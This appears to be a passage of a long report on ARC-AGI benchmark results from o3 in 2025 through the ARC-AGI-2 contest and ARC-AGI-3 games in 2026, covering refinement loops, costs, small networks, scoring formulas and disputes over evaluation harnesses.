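The version of o3 released to customers in April 2025 scored much lower. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports 41% on the semi-private tasks at the low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. At medium, the model answered only 93 of the 100 tasks, and ARC Prize marked the other seven wrong.

At the high setting it answered only 37 tasks and got 82% of them right. ARC Prize left this result off its leaderboard because the model returned too few answers. The 82% probably also overstates the model's ability, since the tasks it didn't answer tended to be ones that models using less computation were less likely to solve. In the tests, correct answers generally arrived sooner and used fewer tokens than wrong ones, so a long chain of reasoning was often a sign that the model was stuck.

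OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model from the one tested in December. It had less computation available per answer, could take in images, and had further training for use as a chat product. OpenAI also said that it hadn't trained the released version directly on ARC. Any of these changes could have lowered the score, and the published results don't show which ones did. The December scores show what OpenAI's technology could do under favourable conditions, but they were a poor guide to what customers would get.

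Even so, 53% was well above the scores ARC Prize had seen from other models that wrote a single chain of reasoning, which rarely got past about 30%. In a comparison by Akyürek and colleagues, DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 scored 20.5% on the public tasks, so writing out the reasoning was evidently not enough by itself to score highly.

### Was scale enough?

The fourth premise of Chollet's 2024 argument was that scaling language models had barely raised their ARC scores. He thought o3 confirmed this. In ARC Prize's analysis he wrote that training a bigger model of the same design on more data "is not enough", and that giving GPT-4 more computation could not have produced o3's results. He also called o3 a genuine breakthrough in adapting to new tasks.

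The record up to 2024 supports him if scale means larger models and more pretraining. GPT-4o scored 5% on the semi-private tasks when it answered directly, and every system that passed 50% adapted to each puzzle in some way. But developers can also scale up reinforcement learning and the number of attempts, and o3-preview gained 12 points from more attempts alone. The broader claim that more computation wouldn't help was therefore wrong.

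Chollet went further than the evidence when he wrote that o3 proved "architecture is everything". OpenAI hadn't disclosed the architecture, and the improvement may have come from training an ordinary language model differently. A fair test would compare o3-preview with the model it started from, using the same number of samples, and would also compare it with a version that had no ARC training. ARC Prize hadn't been able to test a version without that training when it published the results.

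A high score did not require a frontier model either. In the same analysis, Chollet reported that a large combination of low-compute Kaggle entries could score 81% on the private tasks. That may overstate what a single working system could have achieved, for the same reason as the 49% from 2020. Still, it suggests that by the end of 2024, small models and search programs could together solve most of a test on which pretraining alone had made little progress.

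## Refinement loops and the cost of an answer: ARC-AGI-2, 2025 to 2026

ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025, three months after o3-preview's result. Reasoning models scored in the low single digits on it that spring. By December 2026, four teams had passed 85% on its private tasks with systems that ran offline on four graphics processors. Scores rose partly because the models improved and partly because developers put them inside loops that check and revise their work. The early loops cost far more per puzzle than ARC Prize had paid human test-takers.

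### How the puzzles became harder

ARC-AGI-2 kept the coloured grids but changed what a solver has to work out. Nguyen and Trinh (2026), in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, summarise four demands that Chollet and his colleagues built into the tasks. Several rules may act at once and affect one another. A task may need several steps, each depending on the result of the one before. A rule may apply only where a cue in the grid indicates it. A symbol may have a meaning defined only within that task, as when a strip of cells along the edge works as a legend for the rest of the grid.

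The grids are also larger and more crowded. Nguyen and Trinh compared the public evaluation tasks with the public training tasks, most of which come from ARC-AGI-1. The median evaluation input has 361 cells and 12 separate coloured regions, against 100 cells and 6 regions in the training set. Larger grids are harder to get right because one wrong cell makes the whole answer wrong. A solver that gets each cell right 99.9% of the time, with independent errors, would complete a 100-cell grid correctly about 90% of the time and a 361-cell grid about 70% of the time.

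ARC Prize tested the tasks on members of the public with no special training. According to *ARC Prize 2025*, between two and ten people tried each task, and the designers kept only tasks that at least two of them solved. The official human score of 100% therefore describes the testers as a group. The average tester solved about 60%, so the contest's 85% target is well above a typical person's score.

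### One turn of a refinement loop

A refinement loop proposes an answer or a program, checks it against feedback and revises it. ARC Prize (2025) called such loops the central theme of that year's progress. The following puzzle, which is far simpler than a real one, includes a cue of the kind that ARC-AGI-2 uses:

```
Example 1     1 0 3 0 0  ->  1 0 0 0 3
Example 2     2 0 0 3 0  ->  2 3 0 0 0
New input     2 0 0 0 4  ->  ?
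```

1. **Propose.** A language model studies the examples and writes a program that leaves the first cell alone and slides the other coloured cell to the right-hand end.
2. **Run.** Ordinary software applies the program to both inputs. Example 1 comes out right, but Example 2 gives 2 0 0 0 3.
3. **Feed back.** The software tells the model that the second and fifth cells of Example 2 are wrong, and what they should have been.
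4. **Revise.** The model can now see that the cell went to the wrong end, and that the examples differ in their first cell. It rewrites the program to slide the cell right after a 1 and left after a 2.

The new program fits both examples and turns the new input into 2 4 0 0 0. A fresh attempt would not have used the information from the first failure, which is probably why revision helped Greenblatt's GPT-4o system more than extra samples did. But the loop stops as soon as a program fits the examples, so, like a plain search, it can return a wrong rule that happens to fit them.

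ARC Prize uses the term much more broadly. *ARC Prize 2025* counts test-time training as a refinement loop, with the network's weights as the program, and it treats a model's chain of reasoning as a program in ordinary language. Models often detect their own mistakes as they reason. In one passage that ARC Prize published, Claude Opus 4.5 detects that its solution breaks one of the puzzle's constraints and rechecks the arrangement. But by this definition, nearly every successful ARC system since 2023 has used a refinement loop. The narrower kind, in which outside software checks each attempt, is easier to evaluate because developers can add it to an existing model and measure the difference.

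### Evolving programs in Python and English

The leading public systems of mid-2025 ran many such loops in parallel. In evolutionary program synthesis, a model writes a population of candidate programs, software scores them on the examples, and the model revises or combines the better ones to produce the next generation. Jeremy Berman won ARC Prize's second leaderboard in 2024 by evolving Python programs. In *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*, he describes using the same method in 2025 with plain English instructions instead of Python functions, which raised the ARC-AGI-2 record from 25% to 29.4%. His system used xAI's Grok-4, according to *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026).

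Some rules are much easier to write in English than in code. "Complete the damaged pattern" takes four words, but a program needs an exact definition of damage. But a model has to carry out the English instruction, so a wrong grid may mean the instruction was wrong or the model followed it badly.

Berman's system also scored 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1 at $8.42 per task. He described this as 25 times more efficient than o3, based on an estimate of $200 per task for o3-preview. ARC Prize later lowered that estimate to $26, which would make his system about three times cheaper.

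Eric Pang stayed with Python and added a library of useful programs from earlier puzzles, which his system offered to the model on later ones, much as Chollet had proposed for his own design. The system scored 26.0% on ARC-AGI-2, slightly below Berman's, and 77.1% on ARC-AGI-1 at an estimated $2.56 per task, less than a third of Berman's cost. The two systems differed in other ways, so the saving can't all be attributed to the library. Still, the result is better evidence that a growing library helps than Chollet had in 2024.

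A third system, SOAR, improved the model that wrote the programs. Its developers, Julien Pourcel, Cédric Colas and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, trained an open language model on the records of its own searches, then searched again with the improved model. SOAR reached 52% on ARC-AGI-1 without using a hand-written language of primitives or learning from human solutions. The approach did not transfer easily to the harder puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code* reports that Trelis worked for three months on extending SOAR to them and ended with a semi-private score of 1.67%.

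Evolutionary search can therefore score anywhere from under 2% to nearly 30% on ARC-AGI-2, and the quality of the model's proposals probably accounts for much of the difference. If no candidate is close to the right rule, feedback can't help much. *ARC Prize 2025* similarly says that developers could noticeably improve the commercial models of late 2025 by adding an external refinement loop, but only where the model already knew enough about the subject.

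### What a loop adds, and what it costs

The clearest measurement of a refinement loop comes from the start-up Poetiq, because ARC Prize tested the same model with and without Poetiq's loop. Google's Gemini 3 Pro alone scored 31% on the semi-private tasks at $0.81 per task. With the loop, it scored 54% at $31 per task, according to IntuitionLabs, which says ARC Prize reported the result on 5 December 2025. The loop therefore added 23 points and multiplied the cost by about 38. Poetiq reported similar accuracy with Claude Opus 4.5 at about $60 per task, so the loop evidently didn't depend on anything specific to Gemini. It was built for ARC, however, and would need adapting to other work.

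The main scores on the semi-private tasks ran as follows:

| When | System | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | Reasoning models | Low single digits | |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's loop | 54% | $31 |
| By February 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2% | $15.72 |
| February 2026 | Johan Land's solver | 72.9% | $38.99 |
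| Later in 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% | |
| Later in 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 85.0% | $1.87 |

Within two months of Poetiq's result, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro matched it at half the price without an outside loop. Land's solver took the lead in early February 2026, and GPT-5.5 later beat it by 12 points at about a twentieth of its cost. ARC Prize had predicted in December that general versions of these loops would move "behind the API", meaning companies would build them into the models they sell. The falling prices fit that prediction, but better training or cheaper computation could also explain them, and the companies haven't published enough for outsiders to tell which mattered most.

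The later scores also depended on test conditions. Poetiq reached 75% on the public tasks with GPT-5.2 for under $8 per task, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025), but public scores aren't directly comparable with semi-private ones. In *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, Land (2026) reports that his solver scored 76.11% on the public tasks and 72.9% on the semi-private ones. He attributes the drop partly to harder-to-predict tasks and partly to how the test was run. To keep the tasks secret, ARC Prize used a mode of OpenAI's service that stores no data, which also switched off the model's tools. The service was also unstable during the run, and the retries raised the cost.

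The average cost per task also includes a good deal of wasted reasoning. On one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer, used 138,000 to reach the same answer. A system that could detect easy puzzles and reason less on them would cost much less to run, even if it solved no additional puzzles.

By the time GPT-5.5 reached 85.0%, an answer cost less than the roughly $5 per task that ARC Prize had paid people. That comparison leaves out what OpenAI spent on training the model and the cost of a person's schooling. But the price of running a model was no longer a reason to think that automating these puzzles was impractical.

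In its 2025 analysis, ARC Prize took the loops as evidence that companies could now reliably automate a kind of task if the model knew enough about the subject and something could check the results. ARC answers are unusually easy to check because every task comes with its own examples. A lawyer's brief or a business plan has nothing comparable, so a large gain from refinement on ARC needn't mean a large gain there. ARC Prize also suspected that the models' knowledge included ARC itself.

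### The offline contest in 2025

Entrants to the prize competition had much less to work with. Their code had to attempt all 240 hidden tasks within 12 hours on four NVIDIA L4 processors, without internet access. ARC Prize describes the allowance as $50 of computation for 120 tasks. A single run covered both hidden sets, which would explain why ARC Prize put the 2025 winner's cost at about $0.20 per task.

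Nguyen and Trinh calculated that Qwen3.8-27B, an open reasoning model with 27 billion weights, can generate about 21 million tokens in the contest's 12 hours, or roughly 62,000 for each test input. At its higher setting, o3-preview had used about 57 million tokens on a single ARC-AGI-1 task, nearly three times the 21 million available for the whole contest.

NVARC, a team of two NVIDIA researchers, Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget, won in 2025 with 24.03% on the private tasks. NVIDIA stressed that their small model had outperformed far larger and more expensive ones. It had beaten many of them, though Claude Opus 4.5 soon scored 37.6% on the semi-private tasks at 11 times the cost. NVARC started from a language model with 4 billion weights and cut its vocabulary to 16 tokens, mostly colours and markers, so that it could write only grids. The team then trained it on 3.26 million samples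 from about 104,500 puzzles, roughly 90% of them synthetic. For each new task, the released system uses test-time training and compares answers across rotated and recoloured views, much like Akyürek and colleagues' method, but it finds and ranks those answers differently. For each of 16 views, it explores possible output grids cell by cell and drops any partial grid whose probability falls below 20%. It then calculates the probability the model assigns to each surviving grid under eight new views, and submits the two grids that score best on a combination of this probability and how often the search found them.

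This search and ranking follow the ARChitects' winning entry of the previous year. The ARChitects came second with 16.53%, having replaced their ordinary language model with a masked-diffusion model. An ordinary language model writes a grid one cell at a time and can't change earlier cells, while a masked-diffusion model starts with the cells hidden, fills them in any order and can revise the whole grid over several passes. MindsAI finished third with 12.64%, using a heavily engineered version of test-time training.

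Case and Danger combined NVARC's system with AlexNot, a symbolic program, and scored 31.53%. Nguyen and Trinh later found that NVARC's released model averages 28.96% on the semi-private tasks, which Kaggle's running leaderboard uses. If Case and Danger used that model, AlexNot added fewer than three points. Repeated runs of such systems vary by about two points, so one run can't establish a gain of that size.

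### Four teams above 85%

After the 2025 contest, Chollet and his colleagues wrote that engineering was now the main obstacle to high accuracy on these puzzles, but high efficiency still needed new science and ideas. The 2026 contest tested the claim about efficiency by requiring entrants to reach 85% within Kaggle's limits to win the top prize. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* offered $700,000 in all.

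ARC Prize released the results on 4 December 2026. Four teams passed 85% on the private tasks, as Faisal reports. Yi-Chia Chen came first with 91.25%, nearly four times the previous year's winning score, and Tufa Labs came second. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) confirms Chen's score and that he won the Grand Prize. Entrants saw only their semi-private scores during the contest, so they couldn't tune their systems to the private tasks. Repeated use of one set had allowed such tuning up to 2024.

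The efficiency gap had closed within a year, at least as the contest measured it. Whether that took new ideas is harder to say. Faisal credits symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation in general terms but doesn't describe any of the four systems. Nguyen and Trinh give a much fuller account of how one team reached a lower score, 56.67%. They worked with three open models and tested 189 runs on the semi-private tasks:

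| Model | First score | Later score | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVARC's grid model, 4 billion weights | 28.96% | 33.06% | More training on real ARC tasks, better scheduling |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 26.81% | 44.03% | Better use of the time limit, program checks |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, 125 billion weights | | 56.67% | Removing parts of the network to free memory, program checks |

For the second model, Nguyen and Trinh fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B on 1,036 of its own reasoning records, all of which had led to correct answers. They attribute most of the 17-point gain to engineering changes other than the fine-tuning. The system capped the length of the model's reasoning and gave every input one long attempt before any input got a second. After each answer, the model also wrote a Python program, which the software checked against the examples. When a program passed, its output was a reliable second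 answer.

ARC Prize had measured the unmodified Qwen model at 42.4% with no 12-hour limit, at $0.45 per task. All this work therefore brought the model back to roughly what it could already do with more time. Switching to Qwen3.8-Flash-Next then added more than 12 points. This model has 125 billion weights but uses only 6 billion for each token, so it runs quickly but takes up a lot of memory. Nguyen and Trinh removed the parts it used least on ARC-like material, which freed memory to work on more puzzles at once.

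Their result supports the view that accuracy had become an engineering problem, but the engineering consisted of fitting general reasoning models into a small computer. The companies that trained those models had spent far more on training than any entrant could, and the contest's cost per task excludes that spending. The gap between 56.67% and 91.25% is also large, and the winning teams may have had ideas that Nguyen and Trinh lacked.

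They also tried to improve NVARC's model by training it on new synthetic puzzles, but this failed. They built 12,000 rules, checked that no two behaved alike, and generated 95,993 puzzles from them. Training on the whole collection gave 28.61%, no better than the original model, while training on 1,920 records of real ARC tasks raised the average to 31.72%. The synthetic puzzles differed from real ones in obvious ways. Every input had exactly six colours, and the output had the same shape as the input in only 10% of pairs, compared with 70% in the public evaluation tasks. The experiment suggests that resemblance to the test matters more than the number or variety of the rules. It doesn't show that synthetic data is useless, since NVARC's model had learned mostly from it.

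### How small can a solver be?

Several researchers instead approached ARC with networks that were not trained on any text. Their results cast doubt on the idea that a solver needs enormous scale or a knowledge of language.

CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, is the most extreme case. It has 76,000 weights, about one fifty-thousandth as many as NVARC's model, and starts each puzzle with random weights. It trains on that puzzle alone for about 20 minutes on a home graphics card, then discards the network. Following the minimum description length principle, the training looks for the shortest description of the puzzle's grids and produces the missing output as part of that description. CompressARC solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks and 4% of ARC-AGI-2.

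CompressARC's scores are low, but it is the cleanest test here of learning from a few examples, because it uses no earlier puzzles. It also bears on Chollet's programme, because it uses gradient descent to do something similar to finding the shortest model, which he had assumed requires a search through explicit programs. Liao and Gu did build in some prior knowledge. They designed the network to treat rotated or recoloured puzzles alike, while other systems learn such symmetries from data.

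The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, has 7 million weights and is in effect a refinement loop inside a network. It holds the puzzle, a current answer and a set of numbers that serve as working notes. In each of up to 16 steps, it updates the notes several times, then uses them to revise the answer. TRM scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. In the spring of 2025, those scores would have put it ahead of commercial reasoning models with many thousands of times as many weights.

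TRM's design may not explain its performance, judging by a study of its predecessor, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model. That model has two connected modules, one of which updates more slowly than the other, and its developers credited this structure for its ability. In August 2025 ARC Prize reported that an ordinary network of similar size did almost as well. Repeated revision of the answer mattered much more, especially during training. Most of the score also came from training on the examples of the test puzzles themselves, and training on other puzzles helped little.

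Vakde's 67-cent network scored 44% and 7% on the two versions, almost matching TRM. It is a small transformer, the standard design behind language models, with no special recursive structure. He trained it from scratch on the public training puzzles and the examples from the evaluation puzzles, hiding only the answers. Because two such different designs scored so similarly, the training method they share probably explains more of the result than their architecture does.

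These networks show that a system can solve nearly half of ARC-AGI-1 without language or great size. The evidence from ARC-AGI-2 was much weaker at first, because the small networks solved fewer than one task in ten while larger models kept improving. Someone could reasonably have concluded that tasks with interacting rules and new symbols require the broad knowledge of language models.

A 2026 result makes that harder to maintain. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the contest's running leaderboard. Nguyen and Trinh's best run with NVARC's model, which is about 50 times larger and began as a language model, scored 34.86% on the same tasks. Language pretraining is evidently not essential for solving a third of the harder puzzles. But Faisal doesn't say what the small model was trained on. If the data included synthetic puzzles written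 by a language model, as NVARC's did, the small model could have benefited indirectly from that model's language pretraining.

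## Learning rules by acting: ARC-AGI-3 in 2026

In the first two versions of ARC, the designers choose the examples and the solver only has to explain them, whereas a player of ARC-AGI-3 has to gather the evidence by acting, and every action counts towards the score. The best scores rose from below 1% to almost 100% between March and September 2026. Developers and ARC Prize disagreed about how much of that rise came from the models and how much from the software around them.

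### How the games work

On each turn the player sees a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours, or a short series of grids if something is moving. The player then takes one action by pressing one of five keys, choosing undo or clicking a cell. Each game uses only some of these actions. Nothing moves between turns, so the player can think for any length of time without using an action.

In the public game ar25, for example, one key press moves a blue shape three cells left and an orange shape three cells right. After a few more presses, the player may realise that the shapes are mirror images across a vertical line. On the second level, the player can also move the line.

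*ARC-AGI-3* sets out the four abilities that the Foundation designed the games to test: exploration, modelling, goal-setting and planning. In ar25, a player must press keys to see what they do, work out the mirror rule, decide which arrangement would complete the level, and find the moves that produce it. The grid puzzles also tested modelling, but they gave the solver all the evidence and made the goal obvious.

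An in-house studio built the games around core knowledge and avoided conventions such as green for "go". The public sees only a four-character code for each game, because a title might give away the goal. Each game's first level introduces the controls, and later levels combine what the player has learned. To check that two games were different enough, the studio looked for one program that could solve both. The games were probably too similar if that program was at most half as long as the two separate solutions combined.

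Software also played the games at random for up to a million steps, to make sure that luck alone couldn't beat the later levels. Opening levels could be easier to win by chance, and random play wins the first level of the game ls20 about once in 355 tries.

### How people did

The Foundation tested members of the public in San Francisco in 90-minute sessions. Each person had one attempt at each game they played. The technical report reports 486 participants, who made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458 participants. The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes.

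People often failed to finish games, even though the official human score is 100%. In the data ARC Prize released for the 25 public games, players finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten players finished the game r11l, but only 2 of 14 finished bp35. Some failures probably had little to do with ability. The testers asked people to wrap up after 20 minutes on a game, and the $5 bonus for each game solved gave them a reason to abandon hard ones. The Foundation excluded sessions in which people rushed through the games with little effort.

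The forum writer momom2, in *momom2's Shortform*, called the contrast between 100% for people and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers chose the comparison to get a striking result. The criticism is fair, since the 100% describes the testers as a group. But momom2 also estimated that the average person would score between 40% and 80%, and even 40% is 80 times the best model's score in March.

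### From actions to a score

ARC-AGI-3 uses a score called Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE). For level l, let hₗ be the human baseline, in actions, and aₗ the number of actions the player took. According to the technical report, the level score is:

Sₗ = [ min(1.15, hₗ / aₗ) ]²

An unfinished level scores 0. If a game has n levels and the player finishes the first k, the game score is:

E = min[ (1 + 2 + … + k) / (1 + 2 + … + n), (1·S₁ + 2·S₂ + … + n·Sₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n) ]

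The first term is a cap that stops a player from making up for unfinished levels by being very fast on the others. The second is an average that gives later levels more weight. The final score is the average of E over all games.

Suppose a player finishes four levels of a five-level game:

| Level | Human baseline | Player's actions | Level score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 1.3225 | 1 |
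| 2 | 20 | 20 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 3 |
| 4 | 40 | 40 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 50 | Not finished | 0 | 5 |

On level 1 the ratio is 1.25, which the formula cuts to 1.15 and then squares. The weighted scores add up to 8.07, and dividing by 15 gives 53.8%. This is below the cap of 10/15, or 66.7%, so the cap doesn't change the score. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* applies the 1.15 limit after squaring, which would give level 1 a score of 1.15 and the game 52.7%. The Foundation should settle which version is right, but the choice has little effect on the results.

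Because of the squaring, a player who needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets a quarter of the credit. The Foundation wanted to separate nearly human play from much clumsier play, but momom2 objected that squaring makes the score informative only close to human level. The low scores do contain very little information. A model that finished only the first level of a six-level game, as efficiently as the baseline, would score 1/21, or 4.8%, on that game. On the 55 semi-private games, an overall score of 0.5% equals about six such first levels. ARC Prize also tests each model only once, so a difference of a few tenths of a percent between two models could easily be luck.

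To save money, the Foundation also stops a model in official runs once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. It considers the effect on scores negligible because such slow play earns almost nothing. But the levels come in a fixed order, so a model stopped on an early level never reaches the later ones, which carry the most weight.

### Which people set the baseline

Accounts of the human baseline differ because the Foundation changed it. At launch, the baseline for each level was the second-best human player. On 14 April 2026 the Foundation replaced this with the median player and raised the maximum level score from 1 to 1.15 (ARC Prize, *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog*, 2026). In at least one game, an early choice could rule out the shortest solution, so an unusually lucky player might set a baseline that skill alone couldn't match. The two changes together raised scores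 by about half a percentage point.

The median covers only people who finished the level. If an even number did, the baseline is the slower of the middle two results. Two people finished the last level of bp35, so the slower result is the baseline, and the 12 people who failed don't count. ARC Prize used the same definition when it compared GPT-6 Astra with people in September.

A model that matches the baseline everywhere therefore does much better than a typical person. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimated from the published gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48%. At least on the public games, that figure is better for comparing a model with an ordinary person than 100%, which is closer to the standard of a good player who never gets stuck.

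### The scores from March to November

These are the main scores on the semi-private games under ARC Prize's standard harness:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| 1 June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

Not all models were tested with the same instructions. GPT and Gemini models had tended to reply with only an action, which left them no notes to use on the next turn. ARC Prize therefore revised the instructions and told models explicitly that what they wrote would carry forward. It announced the change on 1 June in *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), but decided against retesting six earlier models because that would have cost an estimated $40,000. The earliest GPT and Gemini scores may therefore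 be too low.

There is no record of another change between July and September, but the evidence doesn't rule one out. The toolkit's changelog has no entry after 14 April, but it covers the games and scoring rather than the software that runs the models. In September ARC Prize described a standard harness that lets a model carry forward the notes it chooses to keep, which matches the June instructions.

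Spending may be a bigger problem for the comparison. ARC Prize limits each run to $10,000, but every Astra run it published cost more, and the 62.7% run cost $26,098. If the limit cut short any earlier model's run, part of Astra's lead came from a larger budget. Reasoning effort also differed. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) says there was time to test that model only at high effort. Astra scored 54.8% at its own high setting and 62.7% at maximum. Neither difference comes close to explaining the whole rise since March.

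Later scores are harder to compare. ARC Prize lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72% and GPT-6.2 at 100% in November, but the list mixes scores from different harnesses without labelling them. For example, it shows Astra's 99.95% alongside the 30.16% that Opus 5 scored under the standard harness.

The same list shows that good results on grid puzzles don't guarantee good results on the games. In November, Inkling 2 Small from Thinking Machines scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 61.3% and 2.82%. The games apparently require something that these models lack or that the test conditions prevent them from using.

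### What the harness discarded

OpenAI began to suspect the test conditions when GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. The model had finished the video game Pokémon FireRed and solved open problems in mathematics, so the company examined its attempts at the ARC games. Each turn under the official harness worked roughly as follows:

1. The harness sends the model the current grid as text, with a record of earlier moves and the model's brief notes.
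2. The model reasons privately, then replies with an action and any new notes.
3. The harness keeps the reply and discards the private reasoning.
4. Once the conversation exceeds 175,000 characters, the harness drops the oldest messages.

Because of the third step, the model could see its past moves but not the plan behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every turn. The fourth step removed the record of the moves as well. A grid has 4,096 cells and takes about one character per cell, so the limit leaves room for around 40 grids. The sixth level of the game vc33 takes about 50 actions, so a model could lose access to the start of the level before reaching the end.

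OpenAI turned on two settings it uses in its products ChatGPT and Codex. Retained reasoning keeps the model's private reasoning from one turn to the next. Compaction summarises a conversation that has grown too long, so the model keeps the main points of the older part. On the 25 public games, the two settings together raised Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the text it generated to about a sixth. OpenAI ran this test itself and reported only the combined effect, so the result doesn't show which setting mattered more.

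ARC Prize replied that it uses a standard setup to keep comparisons between companies fair. Chollet then proposed a rule, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Companies may not use a harness that was built for the benchmark or that contains knowledge of its format. They may use general settings if they didn't develop them for ARC-AGI-3 and offer them to everyone who uses their interface. Chollet accepted that companies would then run under different settings, provided they clearly reported the settings and the cost.

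This is a sensible rule, and OpenAI's two settings appear to satisfy it. It also makes the comparison with people fairer in one respect, because the human players could remember what they were thinking a moment earlier. But outsiders can't easily check why a company developed a feature, so the rule relies partly on trust.

In September ARC Prize tested Astra both ways. The provider adapter, its name for the second harness, preserves private reasoning and uses compaction. Both the scores and the costs changed a great deal:

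| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

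With the adapter, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every setting, and the differences are too small to mean much after one run each. Under the standard harness, it scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low reasoning. This may be because a model without private reasoning does its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps, while a model with low reasoning may do that thinking privately and lose it. If so, the standard score depends heavily on whether a model writes down what it will need later.

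ARC Prize still thinks a future general AI should be able to solve the games under the standard harness, and it now publishes both results. Both are useful, but they shouldn't be mixed. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% under the provider adapter with Sol's 7.8% under the standard harness. Under the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large gain for eight weeks.

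### Harnesses that turn a game into a program

*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness called Schema that does much more than preserve a model's memory. It has the model write the rules of the game as a program. The model first decides which parts of the grid are objects and which of their properties matter. It then writes code that predicts what each action will do, checks the code against everything that has happened so far, and uses it to plan. This is program synthesis inside a refinement loop, except that the model chooses which new examples to collect.

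Schema scored 95.35% on the public games with GPT-5.6 Sol, and 98.98% with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, which was used for the games that Opus played badly. Opus 4.8 alone had scored 4.9% on the public games under the standard harness. The researchers reported Schema's scores themselves. When it scored below 80% on a game, they ran the game again with a stronger model or a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result. These reruns can't account for a gain of more than 90 points, but they make the last few points hard to interpret.

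*PRO-LONG*, by Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026), describes a simpler approach. The system saves every observation and action in a log, and the model writes code to search the log when it needs a detail, so it doesn't have to decide in advance what will be worth remembering. In *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, an account of its own system, the software developer Strands Agents reports that the PRO-LONG research found scores similar to Schema's with roughly a fifth as many billed tokens.

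By the end of July, several other systems had nearly perfect public scores. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists Sergey Rodionov's baseline1 at 99.0% for $400, Ryan Brown's Retrodict at 99.9% for $654, and Tycho, by Jens Lehmann and colleagues, at 100% for $2,986. All three check their theories against the recorded history before relying on them. Memory and tools alone don't produce such scores. In May, ARC Prize adapted OpenClaw, a general agent harness, to the games and gave it both, but it scored 5.2%.

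The results are self-reported and come from games that anyone can study. To show how weak public scores are as evidence, the Foundation released a harness that gets 100% on the public games by replaying human solutions. It also reported an early test of whether harnesses work on new games. Researchers had developed several harnesses on the games ls20, ft09 and vc33, without access to the other public games. On a version of tr87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% alone and 97.1% with a harness built by the Duke University team that later made PRO-LONG. On bp35, it scored 0% with and without the harness.

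The Foundation concluded that performance on familiar games doesn't carry over to unfamiliar ones, but the test supports a weaker conclusion, that a harness can help a great deal on some new games and not at all on others. By the Foundation's own description, the Duke harness succeeded on tr87, which wasn't one of the three games the researchers had worked with. It failed on another new game, which only 2 of 14 people could finish. The test also shows that Opus 4.6 could read the grids well enough to play, so perception wasn't the main reason for its score of zero on tr87.

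### From wrong theories to compact notes

ARC-AGI-3 records every move and any reasoning a model reveals, so researchers can see where an attempt went wrong. In May the Foundation examined 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18% respectively. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* explains the method. Staff wrote a correct strategy for each public game, had AI coding tools compare it with the models' reasoning, and checked the findings by hand.

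The most common failure was noticing what an action did without working out how it fitted into the game. In the game cd82, the goal was to copy a pattern shown at the top left by rotating a container and dipping it in paint. Opus 4.7 discovered by its fourth step that one key rotated the container, and by its sixth that another key poured or dipped paint, but it never combined the two observations and scored 0%.

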